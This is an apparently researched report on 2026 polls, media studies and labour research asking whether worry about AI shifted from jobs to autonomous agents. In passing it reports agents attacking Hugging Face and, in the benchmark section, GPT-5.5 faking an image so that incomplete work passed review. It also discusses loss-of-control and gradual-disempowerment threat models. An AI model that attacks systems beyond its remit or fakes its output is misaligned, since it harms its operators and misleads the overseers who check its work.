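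In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, the same three researchers (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) applied a similar method to 42,853 articles from 27 countries, using six categories of risk. Societal risks came first, followed by legal and rights-related risks, content safety risks and cognitive risks. Existential risks came fifth, ahead of only environmental ones. This ranking broadly agrees with the six-country study but does not independently confirm it, because both studies took their articles from the same database over the same period.

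Both studies show that before agents were in wide use, the English-language press wrote far more about social harm and misuse than about AI escaping control. They can't show any shift after October 2024.

### A broader study of how people talk about AI

*Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) took a more open-ended approach. The researchers collected 371,312 newspaper articles from January 2018 to June 2024 and about 1.4 million posts by verified Twitter accounts from January 2018 to April 2023. To identify topics, they represented words as points in a mathematical space, where words with related meanings lie close together, and looked for clusters that recur across the texts. They also conducted 57 interviews with people who work in AI, 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023, using the topics as prompts.

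From this material they identified three debates in which people promote competing frames:

- **Method:** whether AI is something that engineers design from the top down, or something whose abilities emerge as developers add computing power.
- **Mind:** whether an AI system is a passive tool or something more like a person.
- **Morality:** how people should use AI, and in particular whether they should slow its development down or speed it up.

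None of the three arguments is between people worried about jobs and people worried about control. People with either worry take part in the argument about slowing down. The argument about tools and minds matters more for agents, because someone who thinks of an agent as a tool will probably blame the person who misused it, while someone who thinks of it as a humanlike colleague may blame the agent. Anthis and colleagues found that assigning responsibility for AI's effects was one of the main difficulties people used frames to deal with.

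They aimed to build a theory and say they didn't set out to test hypotheses statistically. The newspaper data also end two years before the summer of 2026, and the Twitter data end in the month after GPT-4 came out. The study is therefore more useful for deciding what to count than for the counts it provides.

In 2017, Fast and Horvitz published an analysis of 30 years of AI coverage in the *New York Times*, cited by Anthis and colleagues, that found growing concern about losing control of AI. This casts some doubt on the idea that the press wrote about jobs first and control later.

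### Counting coverage in 2026

Researchers do not yet seem to have published a count of 2026 news articles that separates those about agents from those about jobs. Coverage of agents must have risen, because in 2024 there were no attacks by runaway agents to report. It is harder to say whether agents' share of all AI risk coverage also rose.

Someone could find out by repeating the six-country study with 2026 articles. With the MIT catalogue's finer subcategories, the researchers could count layoffs separately from data centres, and loss of control separately from weak guardrails. They would need to check that the 40 keywords still caught stories about "rogue agents", and to apply the same categories to the older articles for a fair comparison.

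*The AI Risk Observatory* (2026) tracks which AI risks companies mention in their annual reports, and its count runs into 2026. In 2020, 0.9% of reports mentioned AI as a cybersecurity risk and 0.3% mentioned its effects on the workforce. By 2025 the figures were 25.7% and 8.5%. Both had grown roughly 28-fold, so workforce mentions stayed at about a third of cybersecurity mentions.

The 28-fold figure for the workforce is unreliable because only three reports mentioned the subject in 2020. If five had, the increase would have been about 17-fold. Partial data for 2026 put cybersecurity at 53.4%, just ahead of competition, which had led in 2025. But companies mostly used the cybersecurity sections to warn investors about misuse, including phishing, fraud and attacks on AI systems, so the figure is little evidence of concern about agents taking unsanctioned action. Investors read annual reports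 for legal and financial risks, so managers may be worried about the workforce even if their company's report doesn't mention it.

### Worry about jobs kept growing

Public opinion is clearer on jobs than on agents, because pollsters have asked about jobs for longer. The Pew Research Center, a polling organisation in Washington, surveyed 3,488 American adults from 22 to 28 June 2026, about two weeks before agents attacked Hugging Face. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, report that 71% expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024, while only 5% expected more. With samples this large, a rise of seven points is very unlikely to be due to chance.

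The rise was steepest among adults under 30, from 61% to 73%. Among people over 65 it was from 58% to 63%.

Pew has also asked since 2021 whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned or more excited. The share who were more concerned rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, the first full year of ChatGPT, and has hardly changed since; it was 52% again in June 2026. Between 2024 and 2026, concern rose from 39% to 55% among adults under 30 but fell from 56% to 47% among those aged 50 to 64. Expectations of job loss rose while overall concern stayed level, so the rise probably didn't just reflect growing concern about AI in general.

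People can expect AI to reduce the number of jobs without worrying about it, and they are much calmer about their own jobs. In March 2026, 30% of employed Americans were very or somewhat concerned that AI might make their job obsolete, compared with 21% in April 2025 and 24% in May 2023 (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026).

Other polls also found that concern about jobs was rising or widespread. In its 2026 survey with Bentley University, Gallup (2026) reported rising concern that AI would eliminate American jobs. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reported that nearly eight in ten expected fewer jobs within a decade. In May, CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026) reported that most Americans still expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. Large majorities also thought that replacing workers was one reason AI companies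 promote their products.

In one period, the two worries moved in opposite directions. A 2025 YouGov poll found that since March, concern about AI ending the human race had risen, while the share of people who expected AI to cut jobs in their own industry had fallen. This didn't become a lasting shift from one fear to the other, because a year later worry about jobs had risen to new highs in the Pew and Quinnipiac series.

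### The polls of September 2026

After the summer's incidents, several pollsters also asked about control of AI. CBS and YouGov interviewed 2,051 American adults from 16 to 18 September. According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and an even larger share worried that people would use AI to harm others. Many still worried that AI would take jobs, especially those who wanted the government to restrict AI.

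CBS also found that people who expected AI to take jobs were more pessimistic about it in other ways. So for many Americans, the two worries seem to be part of a generally negative view of AI rather than competing concerns. A single poll can't show whether hearing about one danger makes people worry less about another, but experiments could.

A poll by AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago, comes closest to testing the claim about ranking. From 24 to 28 September, it asked the same 2,140 adults how important various goals should be in the government's approach to AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that eight in ten rated keeping AI under human control as extremely or very important, and eight in ten said the same of protecting American workers.

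Control and jobs both stood out from the rest of the list, so people weren't simply agreeing with everything. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, which carries the Associated Press report, reports that only about half gave such a high rating to promoting innovation, and slightly fewer to competing with China.

But people may still prefer one goal over the other when both get equally high ratings. If 80 people out of 100 rate both as very important, the poll gives the same result whether all 80 would put jobs first or all 80 would put control first if they had to choose. The question was also new, so there are no results from before the summer to show whether control had been catching up with jobs or had been level with them all along.

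Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main worry was the loss of jobs, including his own, to trucks that drive themselves all day and night. He then brought up *The Terminator*, the film in which machines turn on humanity, and said he had no control over where AI would end up. He would probably have counted as worried in a poll about either danger.

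### When people have to choose

Asking people to choose between worries avoids tied ratings, but few pollsters have done it, and only one of the available results compares losing control of AI with its effects on the economy. In *Americans Want to Feel in Control of AI* (Foundation for American Innovation, 27 July 2026), a pollster reports asking voters whether they worried more about AI disrupting the economy or falling out of human control. They leaned towards the economy.

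The article gives neither the percentages nor the fieldwork dates. It came out six days after OpenAI announced that its models had attacked Hugging Face, so many or perhaps all of the answers may predate the news. It is therefore good evidence that worries about agents had not overtaken economic worries by early summer, but it can't show what happened afterwards. "Disruption in the economy" is also broader than job loss, although the same article lists job displacement as voters' second-biggest worry about AI, just behind whether they can trust the models.

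The best-known poll question from September was whether Americans were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity or about autonomous agents doing so themselves. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 52% chose the people, 33% chose the agents, and most of the rest gave no opinion.

The question didn't offer jobs as an option, so the result doesn't directly measure concern about them. Even after a summer of stories about rogue agents, more people worried about misuse than about autonomous agents. CBS found the same order two weeks earlier using separate questions, which makes the finding more convincing because the two methods have different weaknesses. Still, a third of the country chose autonomous agents as the greater danger, which is a strikingly large share for a product most people had never heard of two years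 before. Without an earlier measurement, we can't tell how much of that concern was new.

A third way to test priorities is to ask voters to choose between AI and other issues. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters that the magazine *The Argument* carried out between 29 May and 3 June. Twenty-seven per cent said that AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. Of those who thought extinction likely, more than nine in ten (a quarter of all voters polled) left AI out of their top two.

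A voter who ranks AI third, behind prices and healthcare, cares about it, so "don't care" is a harsh reading of the result. Some voters may also have chosen issues they thought politicians could do something about. Still, the result is a reason not to treat a high level of stated fear as a sign of what motivates people. *The Argument* asked before the summer's incidents, and asking again would show whether AI has moved up the list.

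### The same fear at 27% and at 73%

Polls about AI and human survival gave widely different results in 2026, and much of the difference comes from what the pollsters asked.

| Poll | When | What people said | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Argument* | May and June 2026 | Humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% |
| YouGov | November 2023 | Very or somewhat concerned that AI will cause the end of the human race | 43% |
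| Politico | September 2026 | There is at least a moderate risk that AI could wipe out human society | 63% |
| Quinnipiac | September 2026 | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% |

The November 2023 figure is from YouGov (2023), and the Politico figure is from a report by Common Dreams. The shares rise as the claim gets weaker. The 27% covers only people who think extinction is likely, while the 73% includes anyone at least somewhat concerned about something that could potentially happen. Some of the gap between June and September may also reflect the events of the summer, but the Politico and Quinnipiac figures were ten points apart even though both were published in September.

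The question "How concerned are you about the possibility" is awkward because pollsters can't tell from the answers how likely people think extinction is. One person may answer "very" because she thinks it is probable, while another may give it a one-in-a-thousand chance and still answer "very" because the outcome would be so terrible.

None of these questions is specifically about agents, either. People who fear that AI will escape control and people who fear that somebody will use it to design a virus will both say yes to Quinnipiac's question about survival. Some of the answers may not be about AI. When YouGov asked people whether they were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race, without saying which, 41% said they were, almost the same share as for AI in 2023. Far more people in that survey were concerned about technology's effects on misinformation (84%) and privacy (83%).

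A pollster can also make a fear look new by asking about it for the first time. For its 2026 survey, Chapman University in California asked about 1,221 Americans in April how much they feared AI harming politics and AI harming the economy. The fears ranked third and seventh, at 51.9% and 49.7%. Gazzetta's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους*, a Greek article on the survey, correctly reports in its headline that AI had entered the ten greatest fears for the first time. But it also says that this was the first year the researchers had included questions specifically about AI.

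### Has fear of losing control grown?

YouGov has the longest useful record of changes in public concern, having repeatedly asked people how concerned they are that AI could end the human race. Early in 2023, 19% of the 20,810 adults it polled were very concerned and 27% were somewhat concerned, a total of 46%. At least four other possible causes of extinction worried more people than AI did. By November the total was 43%, so the spring's open letters and statements about extinction had not produced a lasting rise.

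The more recent change is split along political lines. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern among liberals rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while concern among conservatives went from 45% to 44%. If liberals make up, say, a quarter of the country, their change alone would add about five points to the national figure.

This is the best evidence that fear of catastrophe has grown since 2023, but the partisan split makes the cause less clear. Everyone had access to the news about Hugging Face, but only one side changed its answer. Party politics probably played a part. A Republican president was dismissing AI guardrails at the time, and people often take their view of a new issue from politicians they already support or dislike. The split is also surprising because, in the news study, right-leaning outlets were the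 ones that wrote about extinction up to 2024.

YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a similar divide in a poll of 18 to 21 September. In that poll, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. AP-NORC found much less disagreement about what the government should do. Similar shares of both parties wanted it to keep AI under human control and to protect workers. Perhaps Republicans see human control as a sensible precaution even if they doubt the danger is great.

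### Polling in the middle of the story

Most of the September polls took place within three weeks of one another, during the heaviest coverage of AI danger yet. CBS began interviewing four days after Amodei's essay, and AP-NORC was in the field when OpenAI's second pause became public. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September, 69% of respondents said they had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. People tend to report more worry about things they have just read about, and the worry may fade as coverage declines.

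The same poll found that 39% of Americans thought AI was having a negative impact on society, the highest share since Reuters/Ipsos began asking in March. But the increase from 36% in August could easily be chance if the August poll was about the same size as September's, which had 1,277 respondents.

Some attitudes hardly changed. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 53% of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, about the same as in March. An agent that breaks into a company's servers doesn't affect most people's daily lives, whereas an employer who stops hiring does. People could therefore become more alarmed about the future of humanity without changing their minds about how AI affects their own lives.

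### Outside the United States

Nearly all of these polls are American, as were most of the companies, incidents and politicians in the news, so opinion elsewhere may have changed differently. In Britain, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported a rise in worry in September after a week of public warnings, though "impact" could cover both jobs and control.

Two Russian organisations, the polling company Russian Field and the science magazine Naked Science, asked about control more directly than any of the American pollsters did. They surveyed 1,800 adults online from 3 to 6 November and asked whether fears that AI might escape human control were justified or exaggerated. Eighteen per cent said definitely justified and 41% said rather justified, while 31% thought the fears exaggerated. Because the question offered both sides, the combined 59% is harder to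 dismiss as an effect of leading wording.

Russians over 60 were the most worried, with 68% thinking the fears justified, compared with 49% of those under 30. In the AP-NORC poll, by contrast, Americans under 30 were more concerned about the speed of AI development than those over 60. The questions differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that young Americans' anxiety may be partly about their own job market and not only a result of their age.

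The Russian poll can't show whether attention shifted from jobs to agents, because it has no earlier results to compare with and no matching question about jobs. It does show that the fear was common in a country whose companies had no part in the summer's incidents, and still common several weeks after the September headlines.

### What experts worry about

Experts have worried less about jobs than the public has. In the second half of 2024, Pew surveyed about 5,400 American adults and just over 1,000 AI experts, most of whom it had found through academic and industry conferences. In the results, published in April 2025, 56% of the public were extremely or very concerned about AI causing job losses, compared with 25% of the experts. Sixty-four per cent of the public expected fewer jobs over the next 20 years, compared with 39% of the experts.

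The gap is even wider on whether AI will improve how people do their jobs. Tech Trenches' *Everyone Hates AI. Half of Them Use It*, a blog post by a software manager, quotes Stanford's 2026 AI Index, in which 73% of experts and 23% of the public expected an improvement. Pew reported the same percentages in 2025, so these shouldn't count as a second finding. The blogger suspects that the difference has as much to do with who owns shares in AI companies as with who has read the research. Experts may well know more about what the technology can do, but they also have unusually good prospects in an economy that relies on it, and few of them specialise in labour markets.

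Low concern about jobs did not mean that agents were the top concern. Late in 2023 the research group AI Impacts asked 2,778 AI researchers how much concern various scenarios deserved. Eighty-six per cent thought that the spread of false information, for example through deepfakes, deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 71% said the same of worsening economic inequality. Fewer said so of a catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with badly set goals. Between 38% and 51% of the researchers put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at one in ten or higher, depending on how AI Impacts phrased the question.

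*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) made its experts choose. It is a Delphi study, a method in which experts give their judgements, see a summary of what the group said, and then have a chance to revise. The researchers asked 272 experts from various countries which three of 24 risks worried them most for the years 2025 to 2030. These were the most common answers:

- weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%)
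- the centralisation of power (23.5%)
- disinformation and influence (22.1%)
- the loss of a shared sense of reality (21.6%)
- dangerous capabilities in AI systems (21.6%)

Just over a quarter of the experts put the leading risk in their top three, about twice the 12.5% expected if each had picked three of the 24 risks at random. Neither job losses nor an AI that pursues its own goals is in the top five. The closest answer to a worry about agents is "dangerous capabilities", but a criminal could also use a system with such capabilities to do harm.

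So the idea that attention moved from jobs to agents doesn't fit these experts well, because jobs were not their main worry to begin with, and no other single worry stood out before the summer of 2026. Both surveys are limited because their organisers decided whom to count as an expert. A group with more economists would probably have ranked jobs higher, and one with more safety researchers would probably have ranked loss of control higher.

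The Delphi study also hints at how a dramatic event might affect such answers. The experts rated severity only for risks in their own field, but they chose their top three concerns from all 24 risks. Overreliance on AI and unsafe use of it ranked eighth among their concerns but only 20th for severity. The researchers suggest that people may worry more about risks outside their own field because those risks are more salient. If so, experts surveyed in the weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, including those who knew little about agents, would probably have ranked agents higher.

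## How do agents change the argument about jobs?

Economists in the 2010s and early 2020s mostly studied AI's effect on work one task at a time, an approach that suits chatbots well. Suppose a bookkeeper is closing the monthly accounts. She downloads the bank statements, matches payments to invoices, writes to suppliers about mismatches, corrects the records and produces a report. A chatbot can draft the letters, but she does the rest and carries each result to the next step. An agent with access to the bank, the mailbox and the accounts can attempt the whole sequence. Her employer may then wonder whether he needs her for this work at all, as well as how much faster she could do it.

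Some researchers expect AI to become a "drop-in remote worker", which an employer could put in a person's place without reorganising anything. Whether an employer would want one depends on what it costs and how often it fails.

### When does an agent pay?

Suppose a task takes an employee four hours at $50 an hour, or $200. An agent can attempt it for $10, and somebody then spends an hour checking the result, which costs $50. If the agent has failed, the employee does the task from scratch for $200. If p is the agent's chance of success, the average cost is:

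10 + 50 + (1 − p) × 200

This is less than $200 when p is above 30%, so even an agent that fails two times out of three would save the employer a few dollars per task.

An agent that barely pays for itself would hardly affect employment. At a 30% success rate, people still spend an average of 3.8 hours on each task, with one hour spent checking the agent's work and 2.8 hours redoing failures. At 80%, human time falls to 1.8 hours per task and the total cost falls to $100. The employer would then need about 2.2 times as many tasks to keep the same staff busy.

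So far, the checker has caught every failure. If she misses one in ten, and the business pays for it later, the agent has to be much more reliable:

| Cost of each missed failure | Success rate above which the agent pays |
|---|---|
| $200 | 30% |
| $1,000 | 50% |
| $5,000 | 79% |
| $20,000 | 94% |

The same agent could therefore be a bargain for drafting product descriptions and a liability for filing tax returns.

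The employer may eventually want to stop checking the agent's work. If a missed failure costs $1,000 and the agent succeeds 95% of the time, the average cost is $74 with the check and $60 without it. Dropping the check is cheaper once the success rate passes about 93%. The employer would save another hour's wages, but nobody would be there to notice if the agent did something it hadn't been asked to do. This calculation also depends on the cost of a missed failure, which is hard to estimate for a kind of failure that hasn't happened yet.

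### Alarmed, patient and excited

*The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, sorts the main views on AI and jobs into three groups.

| Position | What its holders expect | Some of its holders |
|---|---|---|
| Alarmed | AI replaces a large part of white-collar labour within about a decade | Dario Amodei, the economist Anton Korinek, former US commerce secretary Gina Raimondo |
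| Patient | AI displaces and assists workers gradually, over several decades or longer | The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the economist Daron Acemoglu, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus |
| Excited | AI creates more work for people than it eliminates | The investors Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan, and, more conditionally, the economists David Autor and Erik Brynjolfsson |

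They disagree about how quickly AI will become useful for real work, how quickly firms will adopt it, and whether new jobs will appear fast enough to replace the old ones.

The alarmed argument depends on three claims: AI will become able to do most white-collar tasks, employers will adopt it quickly and lay people off, and displaced workers will find too few new jobs. The patient camp disputes the first two, arguing that models still fail at long, complicated work, that their mistakes are hard to predict, and that firms reorganise slowly. Factories, for example, took more than forty years to redesign their floors around electricity. Tawil adds that even if a model is right 99% of the time, people may still have to check all of its work. The cost of that checking is the $50 in the employer's sum.

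The excited camp disputes the third point. If AI makes a service cheaper, customers may buy more of it, or spend what they save on something else that people provide. In one study, Finnish manufacturers that bought advanced machinery between 1994 and 2018 increased employment by 23%, largely because they used it to make new products. But the effect on jobs depends on how much demand grows. In the example above, halving the cost of a task preserves jobs only if demand more than doubles. Tawil doubts that firms would go to court twice as often if lawyers cost half as much.

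The conditional optimists differ from Andreessen, who has written that technology "doesn't destroy jobs and never will". Autor thinks AI could help rebuild middle-class work, but he calls this a possibility, not a forecast. Tawil also notes that the three positions could come true in sequence, with slow adoption for some years and then rapid change if researchers overcome the main technical obstacles.

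Some of the patient camp's evidence is quickly becoming outdated. Tawil's paper, published in April 2026, cites poor results on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. The best score in March was below 1%, but in September the ARC Prize Foundation scored GPT-6 Astra at 62.7% on its standard set-up. This weakens the argument about ability but mostly doesn't affect the arguments about reliability and slow reorganisation.

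### Amodei's forecast

The best-known estimates from those alarmed about AI's effect on jobs are Amodei's. In May 2025 he warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise US unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years (Axios, *Behind the Curtain*, 2025).

The forecast has until May 2030 to come true, but the unemployment figures show little sign of it so far. In *Take the 'messy' job. It will pay off*, the economist Luis Garicano puts US unemployment at 4.1%, half a point higher than when ChatGPT came out. The rate would have to more than double to reach the bottom of Amodei's range. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic's own head of economics, Peter McCrory, argued in July that AI had caused no material rise in unemployment. Still, the unemployment rate could miss part of what Amodei described, because a graduate who can't find an office job may stay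 at university or take work in a restaurant.

Companies do blame some layoffs on AI. The Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live* cites a count by the consultancy Challenger, Gray & Christmas of more than 100,000 such job cuts in the first half of 2026. That is small compared with the roughly 9 million jobs that shrinking and closing businesses eliminate every three months, at the rate the White House gave in 2016. The count also relies on companies' own explanations. Some may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, and others may not mention AI's role in their cuts.

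Amodei repeated his warning in January 2026, but the industry has since become more cautious. Down To Earth's *The AI sword is falling on young job seekers* says AI executives have softened their predictions since May. It suggests they did so because they wanted to reassure investors before selling shares to the public, Americans had turned against AI, and job losses had been slower than feared. The commercial motive is plausible, although a frightening forecast can also advertise how powerful a product is. In September, Anthropic outlined three scenarios for the US job market, according to *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs* (Jassem, 2026), whose headline gives a period of four years. One in five of all white-collar jobs can't be compared directly with half of the entry-level ones, so the two figures don't show whether Anthropic's expectations have risen or fallen.

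### Why are firms hiring fewer young people?

The most discussed evidence of harm concerns people at the start of their careers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, the largest US payroll company, to follow a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. Together, the firms had between 3.5 and 5 million employees in a given month. The paper sorts occupations into five groups by exposure to language models, mainly using the ratings by Eloundou and colleagues.

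Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, the number of 22- to 25-year-olds working in the two most exposed groups of occupations fell by about 11%, while the number in the other three groups rose by about 10%. The exposed groups therefore had about 19% fewer young workers than they would have had if they had kept pace with the others. In July 2025, this gap was 15%.

Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and total employment at these firms grew by about 6%. The gap among young workers arose because firms hired fewer of them into the most exposed jobs. Those already in these jobs did not leave or lose them more often than before, so a law against unfair dismissal would not help the young people who were not hired.

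Brynjolfsson and colleagues also compared two ways of using AI, based on Anthropic's records of Claude use. Employment of young workers fell in occupations where people mostly had Claude do tasks for them, but not in the same way where people mostly used it to help with their own work. This suggests that agents could widen the gap, since their purpose is to do tasks for people. But the gap opened before many firms had agents, so the study doesn't measure their effect separately.

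Other things also changed after 2022. Fortune (2026) reports that economists at Google blamed interest rates for the Stanford result. Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked several alternatives by comparing the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth, and then adjusting for other differences between them:

| Adjustment | Shortfall in employment growth, ages 22 to 25 |
|---|---|
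| None | 17.9 percentage points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 |
| Working from home | 15.2 |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9.1 |
| All three | 8.0 |

Interest rates explain almost none of the gap. Education explains about half, and after all three adjustments the remaining gap is small enough that it could be due to chance. But language models are best at the kind of written knowledge that universities teach, so adjusting for education may remove a rival explanation or part of AI's effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also concede that some of the differences between occupations predate ChatGPT and that the gap is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. They call their results descriptive and don't claim to show what caused them.

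#### The remote-work explanation

In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) blame working from home for much of the decline in junior hiring. Remote work makes beginners harder to supervise and slows their learning, so employers have less reason to hire them. The occupations best suited to remote work are also largely the ones most exposed to AI (the two rankings have a correlation of 0.77). Researchers who look only at AI could therefore attribute the effect of remote work to AI.

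To separate the effects of AI and remote work, Lambert and Schindler used records of 243 million new hires and 407 million online job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, covering 2017 to 2025. When they analysed each separately, a large increase in exposure to either predicted a fall of about five percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025. When they analysed both together, the effect of remote work remained, but that of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

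They then looked at employers' behaviour and found that firms and regions that advertised more remote or hybrid jobs in 2021 and 2022 later hired relatively fewer juniors than otherwise similar ones. The timing also gives their explanation some support. *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, a blog post about the paper, notes that the junior share of hires was already about five points below its 2019 level when ChatGPT came out.

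But when Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for working from home, using Lambert and Schindler's data, most of the gap they had found remained. Brynjolfsson's team counts young people in work, while Lambert and Schindler measure the junior share of new hires. If a firm hires fewer people of every age, the first can fall while the second stays level. Remote work also doesn't obviously explain why the decline is concentrated in jobs where people have AI do tasks for them, or why the gap kept growing into 2026. Lambert and Schindler's data end in 2025, and they say their results don't rule out strong effects of AI on the labour market.

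Studies of firms and workers who use AI have mostly found small effects. Lambert and Schindler cite Humlum and Vestergaard, who linked Danish surveys of AI use to official employment records and found little change in earnings or hours two years after ChatGPT's release. Two years is a short time for firms to reorganise, and that period ended before agents were in wide use.

There is good evidence that young people are having trouble getting into occupations exposed to AI. AI is probably part of the reason, but the evidence that it is the main cause is weaker.

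Anthropic's figures on its own staff concern agents more directly. People Matters' *Anthropic’s junior tech hires drop from 27% to 9%* reports the company's finding that juniors' share of technical hires fell by two thirds. About a third of its machine-learning managers said they were hiring less because of AI. By August 2026, agents at the company were working six times as many hours as the people directing them. Yet Anthropic was still growing and hired more technical staff in total. It is one firm, with unusually easy access to the best models and a commercial interest in showing what they can do, so its hiring may be an early example of a wider change or just an exception.

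### How much of a job can agents finish?

In principle, we can test the employer's calculation on real work. The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety developed with the data company Scale AI, consists of 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, such as animated advertisements, floor plans and data analysis. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. Human judges compare the agent's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work.

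When the test came out in October 2025, with a paper by Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, the best agent completed 2.5% of the projects to that standard. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives these scores for newer models:

| Model | Projects completed to a client's standard |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
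| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |

In July, The Decoder reported a score of 16.1% for Fable 5. According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese report on the test, that figure covered only 218 of the projects because US export controls had interrupted the evaluation. The leaderboard doesn't yet include GPT-6 Astra.

A sixfold improvement in under a year is fast, although some of it came from better harnesses. The newer models worked with a second agent that criticised each draft, and Fable 5 could spend up to $150 on a project, compared with $50 for the others. With a success rate of 15.8%, Fable 5 would lose money for an employer who gave it projects at random, even if each run cost only $10. A sensible employer would be selective. When the test came out, the successes were concentrated in work such as audio editing, logos and written reports, so an agent may already save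 money on these while being useless for architecture.

The index leaves out work that involves talking to clients, so it barely covers customer service, and it includes many visual projects that most office workers never do. On another test, OpenAI's GDPval, experts judged GPT-5.4's work to be at least as good as a professional's 83% of the time, according to Tawil. GDPval's tasks come from 44 occupations that matter most to the US economy and took people seven hours on average. The two results are much too far apart for either to serve as an estimate of how much work AI can do in general.

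The Center for AI Safety also found that longer projects were not harder for the agents. METR's time horizon relies on longer tasks being harder, which seems to hold for software but not for this wider mix of work.

The agents' work was also hard to check. The Center built an AI judge and adjusted it until its ratings of older models' work matched people's, but it then rated the work of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 two to three times too high. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom, and a checker could discover this only by opening the 3D model that was supposed to have produced it. Employers who replace the human checker with another agent may therefore miss more failures than they expect, and so need a higher success rate from the agent doing the work.

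A business can also complete more tasks without producing more of what customers want. According to a September 2026 MIT Sloan article, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases of finished software by only 30%, with no matching increase in downloads. Somebody still has to decide what to build, test it and persuade people to use it. This supports the patient camp for now, though agents may also take over some of those steps.

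OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with the freelance marketplace Upwork, found that demand for freelancers was shifting, with larger budgets and more hours for projects related to AI. Both companies benefit from that conclusion, and some freelancers could be getting larger projects while others get less work.

### Losing influence along with work

Most of the argument about jobs concerns income. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, is about power. It argues that humanity could lose control of its future without any AI system staging a takeover, because institutions would stop needing people. The argument runs roughly as follows:

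1. Companies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers.
2. AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute in more and more of these roles. Organisations that refuse to use it lose out to competitors that don't.
3. As institutions depend less on people, they have less reason to look after them. People also lose ways of applying pressure, such as going on strike.
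4. These losses reinforce one another. For example, companies that earn most of their money without workers can use it to influence laws and public opinion, which makes it harder for voters to protect their remaining influence.
5. Eventually people may be unable to reverse the process, or even to secure what they need to live.

A shop owner who stops paying for a human checker is making a reasonable decision about his own costs. But if most employers and governments make similar decisions, people lose control of far more than refunds. This could happen without anyone wanting it and with every agent doing exactly what its operator asked, so making agents more obedient wouldn't solve the problem.

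*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a similar path, in which widespread use of AI pushes people out of paid work until they can't afford basic necessities. It classes this as an unintentional risk that arises from many systems together, so testing a single model would do little to prevent it. Much of the response would have to involve managing how society uses AI and making sure people's needs are met. Kulveit and colleagues call for international coordination and wide-ranging regulation, which go well beyond retraining workers.

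One objection is that people's influence doesn't come only from their labour. Pensioners don't work, but politicians court them because they vote. People could also own shares in the companies that replace them. The usual reply is that votes and property rights are only as strong as the institutions that enforce them, and that governments with large oil revenues have often been less responsive to their citizens. Norway is a counterexample. It was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that strong institutions can survive a change in where the money comes from. But that is less reassuring for countries without such institutions, and Norway still needs Norwegians to run its government and army.

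Another objection is that AI could strengthen people's position. If everyone had a capable system that faithfully served their interests, it could warn them that they were losing influence and help them organise. But companies and governments would have such systems too, probably with much more computing power, so individuals might understand their situation better without being able to change it.

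Current evidence also falls far short of supporting the premise about labour. Disempowerment of this kind requires AI to replace people in nearly everything institutions need from them, and most of the alarmed camp's forecasts about office work don't go that far. People keep some bargaining power as long as hospitals, building sites and armies depend on them. The fall in junior hiring is at most a very early sign of this process, and remote work may explain much of it.

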